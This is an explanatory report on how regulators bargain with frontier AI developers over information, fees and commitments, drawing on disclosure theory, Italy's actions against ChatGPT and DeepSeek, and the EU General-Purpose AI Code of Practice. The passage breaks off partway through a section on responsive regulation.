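# Regulatory fees, information demands and compliance bargaining with AI developers

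## What regulators ask of AI developers, and what each side can trade

Frontier AI regulation is government oversight of the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer medical questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Only a handful of companies train such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and most are very well funded. The laws of New York and California define a frontier developer as a company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a large frontier developer as one that also has over $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliates. The European Union's 2024 AI Act regulates much the same firms as providers of general-purpose AI models, with extra duties for providers of the most capable models.

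AI regulators want information that only developers have, money to pay for oversight, and commitments to change conduct. Developers can provide these, withhold them, or offer one in place of another, so much of the regulation is bargaining.

### What only the firm can see

Regulators have long depended on industry for facts. *Seeking Truth for Power* (Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson, 2004) studied how American agencies get information from the businesses they regulate. It explains that agencies need this information because firms run their own tests, receive the complaints and own the production process. An agency can try to reproduce that knowledge, but doing so is usually slow and expensive. In the 1990s, when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wanted to establish that cigarette makers were adding nicotine, its chemists tested tobacco, paper and filters hundreds of times without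 learning anything useful, and the evidence that helped came from inside the industry.

AI developers have the same advantage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review for policymakers, lists what developers know and outsiders mostly do not: their training data, the safety problems that came up during development, and the results of their internal tests.

Once a model is on sale, outsiders can learn some of what its developer knows about it. Users report faults, researchers probe the system and competitors look for weaknesses. A model used only inside the company produces none of these signals, and *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the problem this creates for enforcement. An authority normally establishes that an activity falls under its law, then compels disclosure, then judges compliance. With an internal model, it cannot complete the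 first step, because it needs the firm's information to determine whether the law applies. Incident reports help only partly, because they record a failure but not the ordinary operations that led up to it.

The gap matters more because, as *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues, the most advanced systems will be used first inside the companies that build them, perhaps for AI research itself. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes, as a starting point, that developers report what these systems can do, how staff use them, what safeguards surround them and who is in charge of them. Outsiders would have no public information against which to check a firm's answers.

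### Information, money and commitments

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), whose contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, describes four ways a government can get information about frontier AI development: voluntary disclosure by companies, reports required by law, audits by the regulator or a third party, and legally protected whistleblowing by employees.

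Some disclosure laws require a firm to report on a schedule or after a defined event, such as a serious accident, without being asked. Others let officials send a named firm a request for information, with questions the officials have written. The EU AI Act gives the European Commission this power over developers of general-purpose models, and the US Federal Trade Commission can issue a civil investigative demand, often called a subpoena. The difference matters because officials cannot ask about a model they don't know exists.

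Regulators collect cost-recovery fees to cover the cost of oversight and fines to punish rule-breaking. One kind of cost-recovery fee, the assessment, divides a regulator's budget among the firms it oversees. If an office costs €12m a year and oversees four firms of equal size, each pays €3m, however well or badly it behaves. New York charges large frontier developers on this principle. A user fee pays for a particular service, as when a drug company pays the FDA to review a new medicine, and a firm that asks for no service owes nothing. The size of a fine depends on the offence and the need to deter, and the proceeds usually go to the public treasury, so winning a large fine may not help a regulator pay its staff. The source of a regulator's income can also affect its independence. Economists and political scientists call this danger regulatory capture, meaning that a regulator comes to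 serve the firms it oversees.

A commitment is a firm's promise to change its conduct to end or avoid enforcement. The firm might promise to add a warning, delay a feature, pay for outside testing or report more often. Some promises depend only on the firm's goodwill, but the regulator can make others legally binding, so that breaking them is itself an offence.

### Why a firm might talk, and why it often keeps quiet

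One argument in economic theory is that regulators should not need to compel disclosure. Suppose ten firms have tested their models and can choose whether to publish the results. Each has a different risk score, from 1 (safest) to 10, and is numbered by its score. If all stay silent, the regulator can only assume that each has the average score, 5.5, so firms 1 to 5 gain by publishing. The silent firms now average 8, so firms 6 and 7 publish too. That raises the average of the rest to 9, which leads firm 8 to publish, and then firm 9. Only firm 10 has nothing to gain by publishing, and the regulator can infer its score from its silence. Economists call this process unravelling.

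Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) gave the argument a general form. An interested party tries to sway a decision-maker by choosing which data to show. Milgrom worked through the case of a salesman and a buyer, and named a regulated firm and its regulator as another. Let θ be the product's true quality, x the firm's data and r(x) the report it chooses to make. The firm can always disclose all its data, so it will send a vaguer report only if the regulator's estimate of quality is then at least as favourable, which means E[θ | x] ≤ E[θ | r(x)] for every x. A rational regulator's estimates are right on average, so both sides of the inequality have the same mean. They must therefore be equal for every x, and no firm gains by being vague.

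The result needs strong conditions: the firm may conceal information but cannot lie, communication costs nothing, and the regulator can tell when the firm is holding something back. Milgrom also examined a decision-maker who can take in only some of the data. The informed party then shows as many of its most favourable results as the decision-maker can absorb, and the decision-maker assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. The decision-maker is still sceptical, but the informed party no longer discloses everything. A small AI office facing a developer with hundreds of test results is closer to this second case.

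The condition about detecting concealment is the least likely to hold for AI. A silent firm may never have run the test, and *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) shows that this possibility is enough to stop the unravelling. If ten untested firms, whose average risk is also 5.5, join the ten firms above, firms 1 to 6 still publish. The other four stay silent because the regulator can't tell them from the untested firms and estimates the risk of any silent firm at about 6.4.

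A duty to disclose test results can lead firms to test less, because a firm that must publish bad results has less reason to look for them. In Polinsky and Shavell's model of consumers and product risks, society can be better off with or without such a duty, depending on how much testing it discourages. They add that if a government could perfectly control how much firms test, it should certainly make them disclose what they find. For AI, this suggests that a duty to report test results is most useful alongside a duty to run the tests.

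People are also worse at interpreting silence than the theory assumes. In the laboratory games in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), players with private information disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers were not suspicious enough when they heard nothing, at least without repeated feedback. Officials may not behave like laboratory subjects, but a new AI regulator also gets little feedback, because it sees few cases and may wait years to learn what a developer withheld.

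Firms also have simpler reasons to withhold information. A regulator can use a document that admits a problem to support a penalty. Training data and methods are trade secrets, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that protecting intellectual property, competitive position and security are legitimate grounds for withholding them. Anderljung and colleagues worry that such information could be stolen from the regulator's files. What a firm tells one office may also reach any later adversary, including opponents in court. In its tobacco case, the FDA used papers that smokers' lawsuits had brought to light and patent applications in which the companies had boasted of their control over nicotine.

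Coglianese and colleagues add an industry-wide motive for silence. Suppose two firms, A and B, each get a payoff of 10 if both keep quiet about a hazard. If only one speaks, it gets 8 and the other gets 0, and if both speak, each gets 6. Both will stay silent as long as each trusts the other to do the same. Suppose instead that B gets 11 by speaking alone, perhaps because the resulting rule would burden A more, and that if both speak, A gets 4 and B still gets 6. B will then speak whatever A does, and A will foresee this and speak too.

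So the regulator's best hope is to find firm B, or to create one by rewarding whoever discloses information. In the 1970s, when aerosol makers were resisting a ban on chlorofluorocarbon propellants, the S.C. Johnson Wax Company announced that it would stop using them. It had developed water-based propellants twenty years earlier and stood to lose little, and its announcement showed the government that a ban was feasible. An AI developer that already spends heavily on safety testing could have a similar interest in telling a regulator what such testing can achieve. Employees can also inform the regulator, since their interests can differ from their employer's. The industry defends itself by retaliating against those who talk, so regulators promise confidentiality.

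*Seeking Truth for Power* identifies several weaknesses in compulsory information demands. They are politically unpopular when they take a lot of effort to answer. The agency has to know enough to ask the right question, and firms seldom volunteer more than the question covers. The worst problem is that an incomplete answer is very hard to tell from a complete one. When the US Environmental Protection Agency waived penalties for firms that came forward with toxicity studies they should already have submitted, it received 11,000 of them. Some companies blamed unclear rules, but a legal duty backed by daily fines had failed to produce any of these studies.

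Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson conclude that informal contact, such as phone calls and private meetings, generally works better than a subpoena and should usually come first. They accept that this means giving up some transparency. They support their conclusion with reasoning, interviews and well-chosen stories, but they don't measure one method against another. The contact they recommend is also the kind that critics of regulatory capture fear, and it assumes that officials understand the business well enough to hold the conversation.

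### A worked bargain

How much a firm will concede depends on what happens if it refuses. In an invented example, a regulator suspects an AI developer of breaking a safety rule. If the case goes ahead, the firm faces a €300m fine with probability p, and €20m in legal costs and delay whatever the outcome. Fighting therefore costs the firm €(300p + 20)m on average, and it will accept any commitment that costs less.

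The regulator values a win at €100m because a ruling stops harm and deters other firms; the fine itself goes to the treasury. Bringing the case costs the regulator €5m, so if its chance of winning is p, fighting is worth 100p − 5 million euros to it, and it wants a commitment worth at least that much. Assume that each euro the firm spends on mitigation avoids a euro of harm, so that both sides can measure the commitment on the same scale. The settlement range is the set of bargains that both sides prefer to a fight.

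| Chance of a fine (p) | Least the regulator accepts | Most the firm accepts | Halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | €5m | €50m | €27.5m |
| 0.3 | €25m | €110m | €67.5m |
| 0.5 | €45m | €170m | €107.5m |

Where they settle within the range depends on patience and skill. If they split the difference, every rise of 0.1 in p costs the firm another €20m, so a document that changes p is worth money.

Suppose the firm holds an internal test report that would raise p from 0.1 to 0.5. Handing it over costs the firm €80m at the halfway point. If the regulator has a one-in-four chance of discovering a hidden report, hiding it saves the firm an expected €60m, so a separate fine for the omission would have to exceed €240m to make disclosure cheaper. On these figures, the penalty for an incomplete answer has to be nearly as large as the main fine, although such penalties often look like a side matter.

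Information can also help both sides. If the firm believes p is 0.1 and the regulator believes it is 0.6, the firm will offer at most €50m and the regulator will accept no less than €55m, so they fight. If they had shared their evidence and agreed on any value of p, a bargain would have been possible, because the range is always 200p + 25 wide.

A fee can also raise the settlement by strengthening the regulator. Suppose the €3m assessment from the earlier example pays for engineers who can read test results, and their work raises p from 0.1 to 0.2. The halfway settlement then rises from €27.5m to €47.5m. The firm pays €20m more in settlement on top of the €3m fee, which may partly explain why arguments over small fees get heated.

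The bargaining range depends heavily on the assumption that a euro spent avoids a euro of harm. If the measures the firm prefers avoid only 25 cents of harm per euro, then at p = 0.5 the regulator needs €180m of them, which is more than the firm will spend, so no settlement is acceptable to both sides. If a measure avoids three euros of harm per euro, the regulator can settle for €15m. Being able to tell effective measures from merely expensive ones helps an official as much as having a stronger case.

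The model leaves out several things that matter in practice. An open investigation can damage a firm's reputation with customers and investors, which raises the firm's ceiling, although settling may make it look guilty. The two sides will also deal with each other again, so a firm that sometimes reports something to its own disadvantage is more likely to be believed at other times, and a regulator that catches a deception can punish the firm for years. Politics also moves the regulator away from the figure of €100m. Coglianese and colleagues observe that a subpoena gives legislators and the public an impression of swift action and can draw attention away from criticism of the agency, so an official may prefer a public fight to a better private bargain.

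The largest omission is probably the regulator's power to delay a product. Suppose it can hold up a launch for sixty days if the firm fights, and the product would earn €2m a day. The firm will then concede up to €120m more, whatever the evidence. At p = 0.1, the most it will concede rises from €50m to €170m, the same limit as at p = 0.5 without the threat of delay. The regulator can therefore get as much from a weak case as it otherwise could from a strong one. The firm's main reply is to launch somewhere else.

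## Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Italy's data protection authority, Garante Privacy, was the first regulator in Europe to interrupt a major AI service. In March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy through its chatbot, ChatGPT. It acted under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, because the AI Act did not yet exist. OpenAI accepted a list of conditions and restored the service about a month later. In January 2025 the authority used the same power against DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, but the two reached no agreement.

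### Nine conditions for ChatGPT's return

On 20 March 2023 a software bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of paying subscribers, including 440 Italians. Garante Privacy learned of the bug from the press. It also objected that OpenAI had not properly told people that it trained models on their data, had shown no legal basis for doing so and did not check users' ages, and that ChatGPT produced false information about real people. On 30 March the authority's president signed an urgent order barring OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI could not run the chatbot without such data, so it blocked access from Italy, according to IRIS Merlin, a European legal bulletin.

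OpenAI offered a meeting on 3 April, and its executives spoke to the authority's board by video on 5 April. In letters over the next two days, the company promised to cooperate and asked the authority to lift the block. By OpenAI's account, these talks produced a letter of commitments. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) then set out nine measures as legal orders with deadlines. The authority would suspend the block once OpenAI had carried out the seven due by 30 April, and it kept the right to step in again if the company fell short.

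The table shows the responses that OpenAI reported to the authority. They come from Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that ended the investigation.

| Condition | Due in 2023 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Publish a notice telling users and non-users how it trains on their data and what rights they have | 30 April | Published a privacy policy covering training |
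| 2. Give users and non-users a tool to object to training on data obtained from third parties | 30 April | Added an online form for objections and deletion requests from Europe, and an email address |
| 3. Give people a tool to correct false data about them, or to delete it where correction is impossible | 30 April | Took requests through the same form and address, and said it was still researching correction |
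| 4. Show the notice before sign-up, and to existing users on their return | 30 April | Put links on the home, login and sign-up pages and in a window for existing users |
| 5. Stop using contract as the legal basis for training on users' data, and rely on consent or legitimate interest | 30 April | Chose legitimate interest, which does not require asking people first |
| 6. Give users an easy way to object to training on their own data | 30 April | Added an opt-out form |
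| 7. Add an age gate that keeps out minors, going by the age they declare | 30 April | Refused users who gave an age under 13, and admitted those aged 13 to 17 who confirmed a parent's consent |
| 8. Submit a plan for verifying ages, and start using it by 30 September | 31 May | Proposed five methods in May, then on 29 September chose the age-checking company Yoti |
| 9. Run an information campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet, agreeing the content with the authority | 15 May | Ran newspaper notices, an interview and a web page without agreeing the content |

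None of these measures required OpenAI to retrain a model or discard training data. Where a condition did concern the model itself, the authority accepted less than a full remedy. OpenAI could not reliably correct false statements about a person, and later explained that when correction failed, it kept the person's information out of ChatGPT's answers. According to IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*, OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the seven conditions, and the authority let the service return.

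The age-verification plan and the information campaign fell due after the authority had lifted its block on ChatGPT. OpenAI met the September deadline for age checks a day early. On 18 May the authority objected strongly that OpenAI had launched the campaign without consulting it. OpenAI then offered television and radio messages, but in June the authority judged the plans below its expectations and refused to lend its logo. It did not restore the block. OpenAI later attributed the failure to a misunderstanding, and said it had fewer than 400 staff in early 2023 and no marketing department. Its inexperience may explain the failure as much as the authority's loss of leverage does, since a campaign that needs joint approval is harder to deliver than a web form.

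### The €15 million fine and its annulment

The investigation continued after ChatGPT came back online. Garante Privacy sent OpenAI two written requests for information, in April and October 2023. It learned from the answers that over 99% of the data in the first stage of training came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages.

OpenAI struggled most to show when it had chosen a legal basis for training. Under the GDPR a company must be able to demonstrate its own compliance. OpenAI produced a risk assessment first drafted in February 2023, three months after ChatGPT's launch, and an undated analysis of its legitimate interests, which it supplied only when the authority expressly asked. Neither showed that it had chosen a basis before training began. The authority did not have to prove that no earlier document existed, because the missing proof was itself the violation.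 The law thus had some of the effect that economic theory expects from a sceptical regulator, who assumes the worst about a firm that stays silent.

In November 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15m and ordered a new six-month information campaign. Of the fine, €9m was for three linked privacy failings, over the legal basis, the information given to the public and age checks. Another €320,000 was for not reporting the March 2023 data breach to Italy. OpenAI had told Ireland's regulator instead, expecting it to pass the news on. The remaining €5.68m, nearly two-thirds as much as for the three privacy failings, was for not running an earlier campaign as ordered. The total was 1.58% of OpenAI's 2023 worldwide revenue of about €948m, against a legal maximum of 4%, or roughly €38m. The authority counted OpenAI's 2023 changes in its favour, but gave no credit for the short duration of the violations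 because the authority's own order had ended them.

OpenAI went to court, arguing that the fine far exceeded its Italian revenue at the time, according to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI* (2026). In March 2025 the Court of Rome suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full sum. In its final judgment on 18 March 2026, the court annulled the decision, released the guarantee and left each side to pay its own costs (Tribunale di Roma, 2026).

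It did so solely on the question of which authority was entitled to decide. When a company has its main or only EU establishment in one member state, the GDPR makes that state's authority the lead for cross-border cases. OpenAI had no EU establishment when ChatGPT launched, so each national authority could act. It formed an Irish subsidiary in March 2023, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission recognised this as its EU establishment on 15 February 2024, twenty days after Garante Privacy had sent its formal charges. Garante Privacy accepted that violations still under way on that date had to go to Ireland, and sent the complaint about false information there, but argued that it could still punish violations completed earlier. The court rejected this distinction, relying on a 2019 opinion by the European Data Protection Board, the body of national regulators. Under that opinion, a pending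 case moves to the new lead authority unless the old one has already taken a final decision. The judge added that sorting violations into finished and continuing ones would mean deciding the merits before knowing who had the power to decide them.

The Tribunale di Roma therefore never ruled on whether OpenAI had broken the law, and its judgment left the 2023 orders untouched. No further appeal appears to be public, so the annulment stands. According to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), the annulled decision had been the only final GDPR enforcement decision on generative AI in Europe. Under the court's reasoning, any new penalty for the same conduct would have to come through Ireland.

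The ruling weakens the threat of a fine much more than the threat of suspension. The fine took nineteen months to impose, and by then the company had a different regulator. The court also noted that any national authority can still adopt provisional measures when people's rights need urgent protection, even where another country's authority leads. An authority can therefore stop a service within days, but it may no longer be in charge when it wants to punish the company for breaking a condition.

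### DeepSeek's refusal

On 28 January 2025, when DeepSeek's app was newly popular, Garante Privacy asked the two companies behind it what personal data they collected, from what sources, for what purposes and on what legal basis, and whether they stored it in China. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) reports that the companies replied a day later, saying they had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, had removed the app from Italian app stores, and were not subject to the GDPR.

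The authority confirmed that the app had gone from the Apple and Google stores, but found that the website still worked in Italy for people who had already registered. It concluded that DeepSeek was serving Italians and was therefore subject to the GDPR. It also found that the companies had failed to cooperate, had published an incomplete privacy policy in English only, had stored data in China without the required safeguards and had no representative in the EU. On 30 January it ordered them to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy and opened an investigation. The authority's press release, *Intelligenza artificiale* (Garante Privacy, 2025), called the companies' reply "entirely unsatisfactory".

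The order listed no conditions for DeepSeek's return and required only the two companies to act, so its effect depended on them. The website seems to have stayed open. On 10 December 2025 officials from a different Italian authority asked the chatbot questions, including one about Pythagoras's theorem, and it answered them. Garante Privacy does not appear to have published any result of its investigation, although its summary of its work in 2025 lists the block first (Garante Privacy, 2026).

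### The competition authority's bargain with DeepSeek

Officials from Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, which also enforces consumer law, questioned DeepSeek's chatbot. The authority had opened a case on 2 April 2025 because DeepSeek did not warn users clearly about hallucinations, the false or invented statements that language models sometimes produce. The only warning was in English, even for people writing in Italian, and described answers as "for reference only". DeepSeek did not reply to the opening notice, so the authority published the notice in its bulletin in June. In late August the company asked to see the file, and in September it offered commitments through lawyers in Milan.

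AGCM (2025) accepted the revised offer on 16 December 2025 and made it binding, a power that the European Commission also has under the AI Act. The terms have no end date:

- A permanent notice in Italian below the box where users type, and another on the sign-up page, telling them to check answers because they may contain inaccuracies.
- A further warning in Italian inside answers on sensitive subjects such as medicine, law and finance.
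- A full Italian translation of the terms of use, shown by default to users with Italian internet addresses.
- Training for DeepSeek's staff in Italian consumer law, and technical work to reduce hallucinations.

DeepSeek had 90 days to carry out these measures and 120 days to report on them. In return, the authority closed the case without finding an infringement. It can reopen the case if DeepSeek does not do what it promised, if the facts change, or if the company's information proves incomplete, inaccurate or misleading. A breach is punishable by a fine of between €10,000 and €10m, and for repeated breaches the authority can suspend the business for up to thirty days.

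DeepSeek's promises to the AGCM do not protect it from other regulators, and the communications authority, AGCom, might still intervene. AGCom declined to give the opinion that the AGCM had asked for. It argued that DeepSeek worked as a search engine and so came under the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms, which AGCom enforces in Italy. The AGCM disagreed, partly because of its December test, but AGCom reserved the right to act.

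### Why OpenAI bargained and DeepSeek at first did not

Lost Italian sales can hardly explain why OpenAI acted so quickly. If Italy had supplied 2% of OpenAI's 2023 revenue, a share assumed here for illustration, a month's closure would have cost about €1.6m. OpenAI had larger interests in Europe. It had 1.8 million monthly users in Italy, had started charging for a premium version in February, and had formed its Irish subsidiary six days before the block. Many other data protection authorities were sending it questions, and they could have copied an unresolved Italian order. Italy's conditions were mostly notices and forms, a small burden by comparison, so both sides could have accepted a wide range of terms.

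DeepSeek had much less to lose. Its service was free, it ran no advertising campaigns in Italy, and it had no offices outside China. Removing the app lost it no Italian sales, and the website kept working. Satisfying Garante Privacy would probably have been expensive, because the authority objected to DeepSeek storing data in China as well as to the wording of a policy. Accepting that the GDPR applied would also have exposed DeepSeek to similar demands from every other EU country. The AGCM's demands were far cheaper to meet, and closing its case spared DeepSeek a finding against it. DeepSeek's lawyers wrote of its keen interest in cooperating but gave no reason for its earlier silence, so it is an inference that DeepSeek cooperated with the AGCM because doing so was cheaper.

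An office in the EU gives regulators a local entity to fine, but it also gives the company a single lead authority, which is how OpenAI escaped the Italian penalty. DeepSeek has no EU establishment, so it has no lead authority to protect it from the other national regulators, but those regulators have little leverage over it beyond restricting access to their markets.

### What the authorities could check

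Garante Privacy could check many of OpenAI's promises by looking for the notice, links and forms on the website, and it knew from the newspapers what kind of campaign had run. It had no comparable way to check whether an objection kept someone's data out of training. When it asked in October 2023 whether OpenAI used particular techniques to find names and other personal data in training text, OpenAI referred it back to a general description of its safeguards. The age checks relied on trust too. At first, users declared their own age. Later, Yoti checked it from a selfie, an identity document or a credit card, and passed OpenAI only a session number and the result. That protected users' privacy, but it left the authority relying on a contract, certificates and the company's own assessment.

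The AGCM's bargain likewise combines commitments that are easy to check with ones that are hard to check. Anyone in Italy can see whether DeepSeek has added the warnings. DeepSeek's *Formulario impegni* (2025) also promises to reduce hallucinations, but it sets no target rate and no agreed test. DeepSeek described several of the measures as already in place, such as adjusting the reward system used in training to penalise false answers, so it could report compliance without changing much. The AGCM accepted the promise as a welcome extra, since it considered the warnings and the translation enough to settle its complaint. If DeepSeek did break the terms, the authority would have to collect its fine from a company whose only offices are in China.

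## The European code of practice: signing in return for lighter supervision

The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025, a year before it could punish any developer of general-purpose AI models. The code turns the AI Act's broad duties into detailed steps. Signing is voluntary, and a company that signs and follows the code can expect lighter supervision from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act. The Commission made this offer to all developers at once, whereas Italy's authorities dealt with OpenAI and DeepSeek separately, after opening a case against each.

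The duties took effect on 2 August 2025. Every provider must document its models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of the most capable models ("models with systemic risk" in the Act) must also assess and reduce large-scale dangers and report serious incidents. The Commission could enforce these duties only from 2 August 2026. The think tank interface sees the code as a response to a familiar problem in regulating fast-moving technology: very specific rules soon become obsolete, while vague ones leave companies unsure how to comply. The Act sets out general duties, and the code explains in more detail how to meet them.

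### How companies shaped the drafts

In September 2024 the European Commission appointed thirteen independent experts to write the code. About 1,000 people from companies, campaign groups and universities could comment on successive drafts. Model developers also had their own workshops with the experts because, the Commission explained, the code was addressed mainly to developers.

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, describes unequal access to the drafting process. Fifteen US companies made up nearly half of the reported guest list for the developers' workshops. Other participants had to submit questions in advance and could not unmute themselves in meetings. Campaigners got their own workshop only after the third draft, when officials told them to expect only minor changes. Google complained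 that other stakeholders heavily outweighed developers, who were outnumbered but had better access.

The companies' main leverage was that they could refuse to sign. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, argue that some officials had come to measure the code's success by whether large technology firms signed it, so the firms could dilute it by threatening to refuse. Nemitz had recently retired from the Commission, and Oueslati works on AI policy at a think tank. They report that a few leading US firms had exclusive access to a late version of the text. In April, Euronews (2025) reported that the US government had added pressure with a letter opposing the code. The Commission could have given the code official force without any signatures, but that would probably have meant an open dispute with both the firms and Washington.

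According to Deutscher Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025), an entry in the German parliament's lobby register, Microsoft sent its comments on the second draft to Germany's economics ministry in February 2025 and its comments on the third draft in April. The table compares Microsoft's requests with the changes that Corporate Europe Observatory traced between the two drafts.

| Subject | What companies asked for | What happened |
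|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Google and Microsoft: make it an optional risk | The third draft did so. Under the final text, signatories must consider discrimination when they list possible risks, but they judge whether it is systemic |
| Copyright in datasets from third parties | Google and Microsoft: drop duties to prove compliance | The third draft replaced due diligence with "reasonable efforts", and the final chapter has no separate measure on it |
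| Risk assessment of each new model four weeks after notifying the Commission | Microsoft: remove it | The four-week deadline now applies to the company's general safety framework |
| Testing by outside experts | Microsoft: make it optional | Signatories must use outside evaluators or justify an exception |
| Harmful manipulation of people | Microsoft: take it off the list of mandatory risks | It stayed on the list |
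| Near misses | Microsoft: remove all reporting | A near miss needs no incident report of its own, but it can oblige a company to update its report on the model |

The companies did best on copyright and discrimination, and worst on safety testing. A change that matches a company's request was not necessarily caused by it, since other participants may have wanted the same thing and the experts had to stay within the Act. The experts also dropped the numerical performance indicators of earlier drafts, and wrote in the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that readers should not expect them back.

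### What a signatory promises

Under the transparency chapter, a signatory fills in a standard form describing its model and keeps the form up to date. The AI Office sees the form only if it asks. Businesses that build products on the model can also ask for the parts they need and should generally get them within 14 days, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act Code Of Practice*.

Companies that sign the copyright chapter commit to adopting a copyright policy and applying it. *AI Act*, a guide by the French law firm UGGC Avocats, lists the main measures: collect only content the company may lawfully use, respect rights holders' opt-outs, reduce the risk that the model will reproduce protected work, and give rights holders a way to complain. None of these measures involves regular reports to the AI Office.

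The third chapter, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), requires nearly all the documents that signatories send to the AI Office without being asked. It applies only to models with systemic risk. A signatory writes a framework explaining how it will judge whether a risk is acceptable, then applies that framework to each model in a Model Report.

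| Document | When the AI Office gets it |
|---|---|
| Safety and security framework, unredacted | Unasked, within five business days of the company's final approval, and again after each update |
| Model Report, unredacted except where national security law requires | Unasked, by the day the model goes on the market |
| Updated Model Report | Unasked, within five business days of approval, and at least every six months for the company's most capable models unless an exception applies |
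| First report of a serious incident | Unasked, within 2 days for major disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm |
| Later incident reports | Unasked, every four weeks until the company resolves the incident, with a final report within 60 days after that |
| Standard form describing the model | On request |
| Detailed description of the model's architecture, tests and safeguards | On request, for at least ten years after launch |
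| Extra samples from safety tests, and records of key safety decisions | On request |

Several provisions address information problems that economic theory predicts. In Milgrom's account, an informed party shows a busy decision-maker only its most favourable results. The code therefore requires a signatory's Model Report to include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The report must also describe how the company expects to develop the model over the next six months. To make firms less afraid of reporting incidents, the chapter says that an incident report is not an admission of wrongdoing, although it doesn't promise immunity.

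The chapter only partly covers models that a company uses internally. The framework must cover models in development and forecast when the company will reach a higher level of risk, and the Act requires companies to notify the Commission of the most advanced models they are developing. But the full Model Report is due only when a company puts a model on the market, so the company may never write one for a model it keeps internal. The public sees even less, because companies publish summaries only where these help to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive commercial information.

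### What a signature earns

The main benefit of signing is a recognised way to show compliance. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is adequate for this purpose. The Commission says it will concentrate on whether signatories follow the code, so they know in advance what officials will look for. UGGC Avocats calls this a presumption of compliance, but under the safety chapter, following the code is not conclusive evidence that a company has met its obligations. The AI Office could accept that a signatory had followed every step and still find that it had broken the Act.

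Providers that do not sign the code must find their own way to demonstrate compliance. The Commission expects them to report how they intend to comply, and Nemitz and Oueslati point out that it takes a lot of effort to show that an alternative method works as well as the code. Non-signatories therefore face extra work even if officials do not intend to treat them harshly.

Signatories can also expect more trust, most clearly over launch dates. If the Model Report isn't ready, a signatory may launch with a shorter interim report and send the full one up to 15 business days later, provided the AI Office believes it is acting in good faith. For the developer in the earlier worked example, whose product would earn €2m a day, launching three weeks sooner is worth €42m. Signatories also sit on a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the code.

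The Commission must consider commitments made under the code when it sets a fine, but the Act specifies no discount. A company that kept most of its commitments could reasonably ask for a lower fine, though the Commission might also count a broken one against it.

During the year before enforcement began, the AI Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with providers, in which it received information about their models and discussed how they could assess and reduce risks better. The European Commission, in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, describes these dialogues as its "first tool of choice" and says they will continue, and perhaps intensify, now that it has formal powers. Where dialogue is not enough, it intends to use those powers, which include fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover and removing a model from the market.

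### Who signed

Kroet (2025) reported in early August that about 26 companies were among the first to sign. The European Commission's current list, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, has 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI. The Chinese rivals DeepSeek and Alibaba are not among them.

Mistral and the German image-model developer Black Forest Labs signed the code after trying to delay the Act. In early July 2025 they were among more than 45 companies that asked the Commission to postpone the Act by two years, partly because they thought the code went beyond it. A Commission spokesperson replied that there would be no grace period and no pause, according to The Decoder's *No grace period, no pause* (2025).

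Meta refused. Its chief lobbyist had ruled out signing in February 2025 unless the text changed significantly, and on 18 July, eight days after publication, the company confirmed its decision. It argued that the code went beyond the Act and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", a remark quoted in *How to Comply With the EU’s AI Act*. Nemitz and Oueslati suggest another motive, that US companies used refusal to signal support for their own government. Meta was still the notable exception among leading Western developers in August 2026, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*

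Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. In July 2025 it said on X that it supported AI safety, but it called the copyright provisions an overreach and said that other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation. The Commission still lists xAI as having signed only the safety chapter.

### Answering cooperation with leniency

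The code's design resembles a theory of enforcement that the political scientist John Scholz set out in 1984. He described inspection as a game that a firm and an agency play repeatedly. In any single round, the firm gains by cutting corners and the agency gains by enforcing every rule strictly, but both would do better if the firm complied in good faith and the agency overlooked small faults. They can sustain that cooperation if the agency starts out lenient, becomes strict when the firm cheats, and returns to leniency when the firm reforms.

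Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite developed the idea in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They pictured enforcement as a pyramid, with persuasion at the base, warnings and penalties above it, and the loss of a licence at the top. A regulator rarely has to revoke a licence if firms believe it would.

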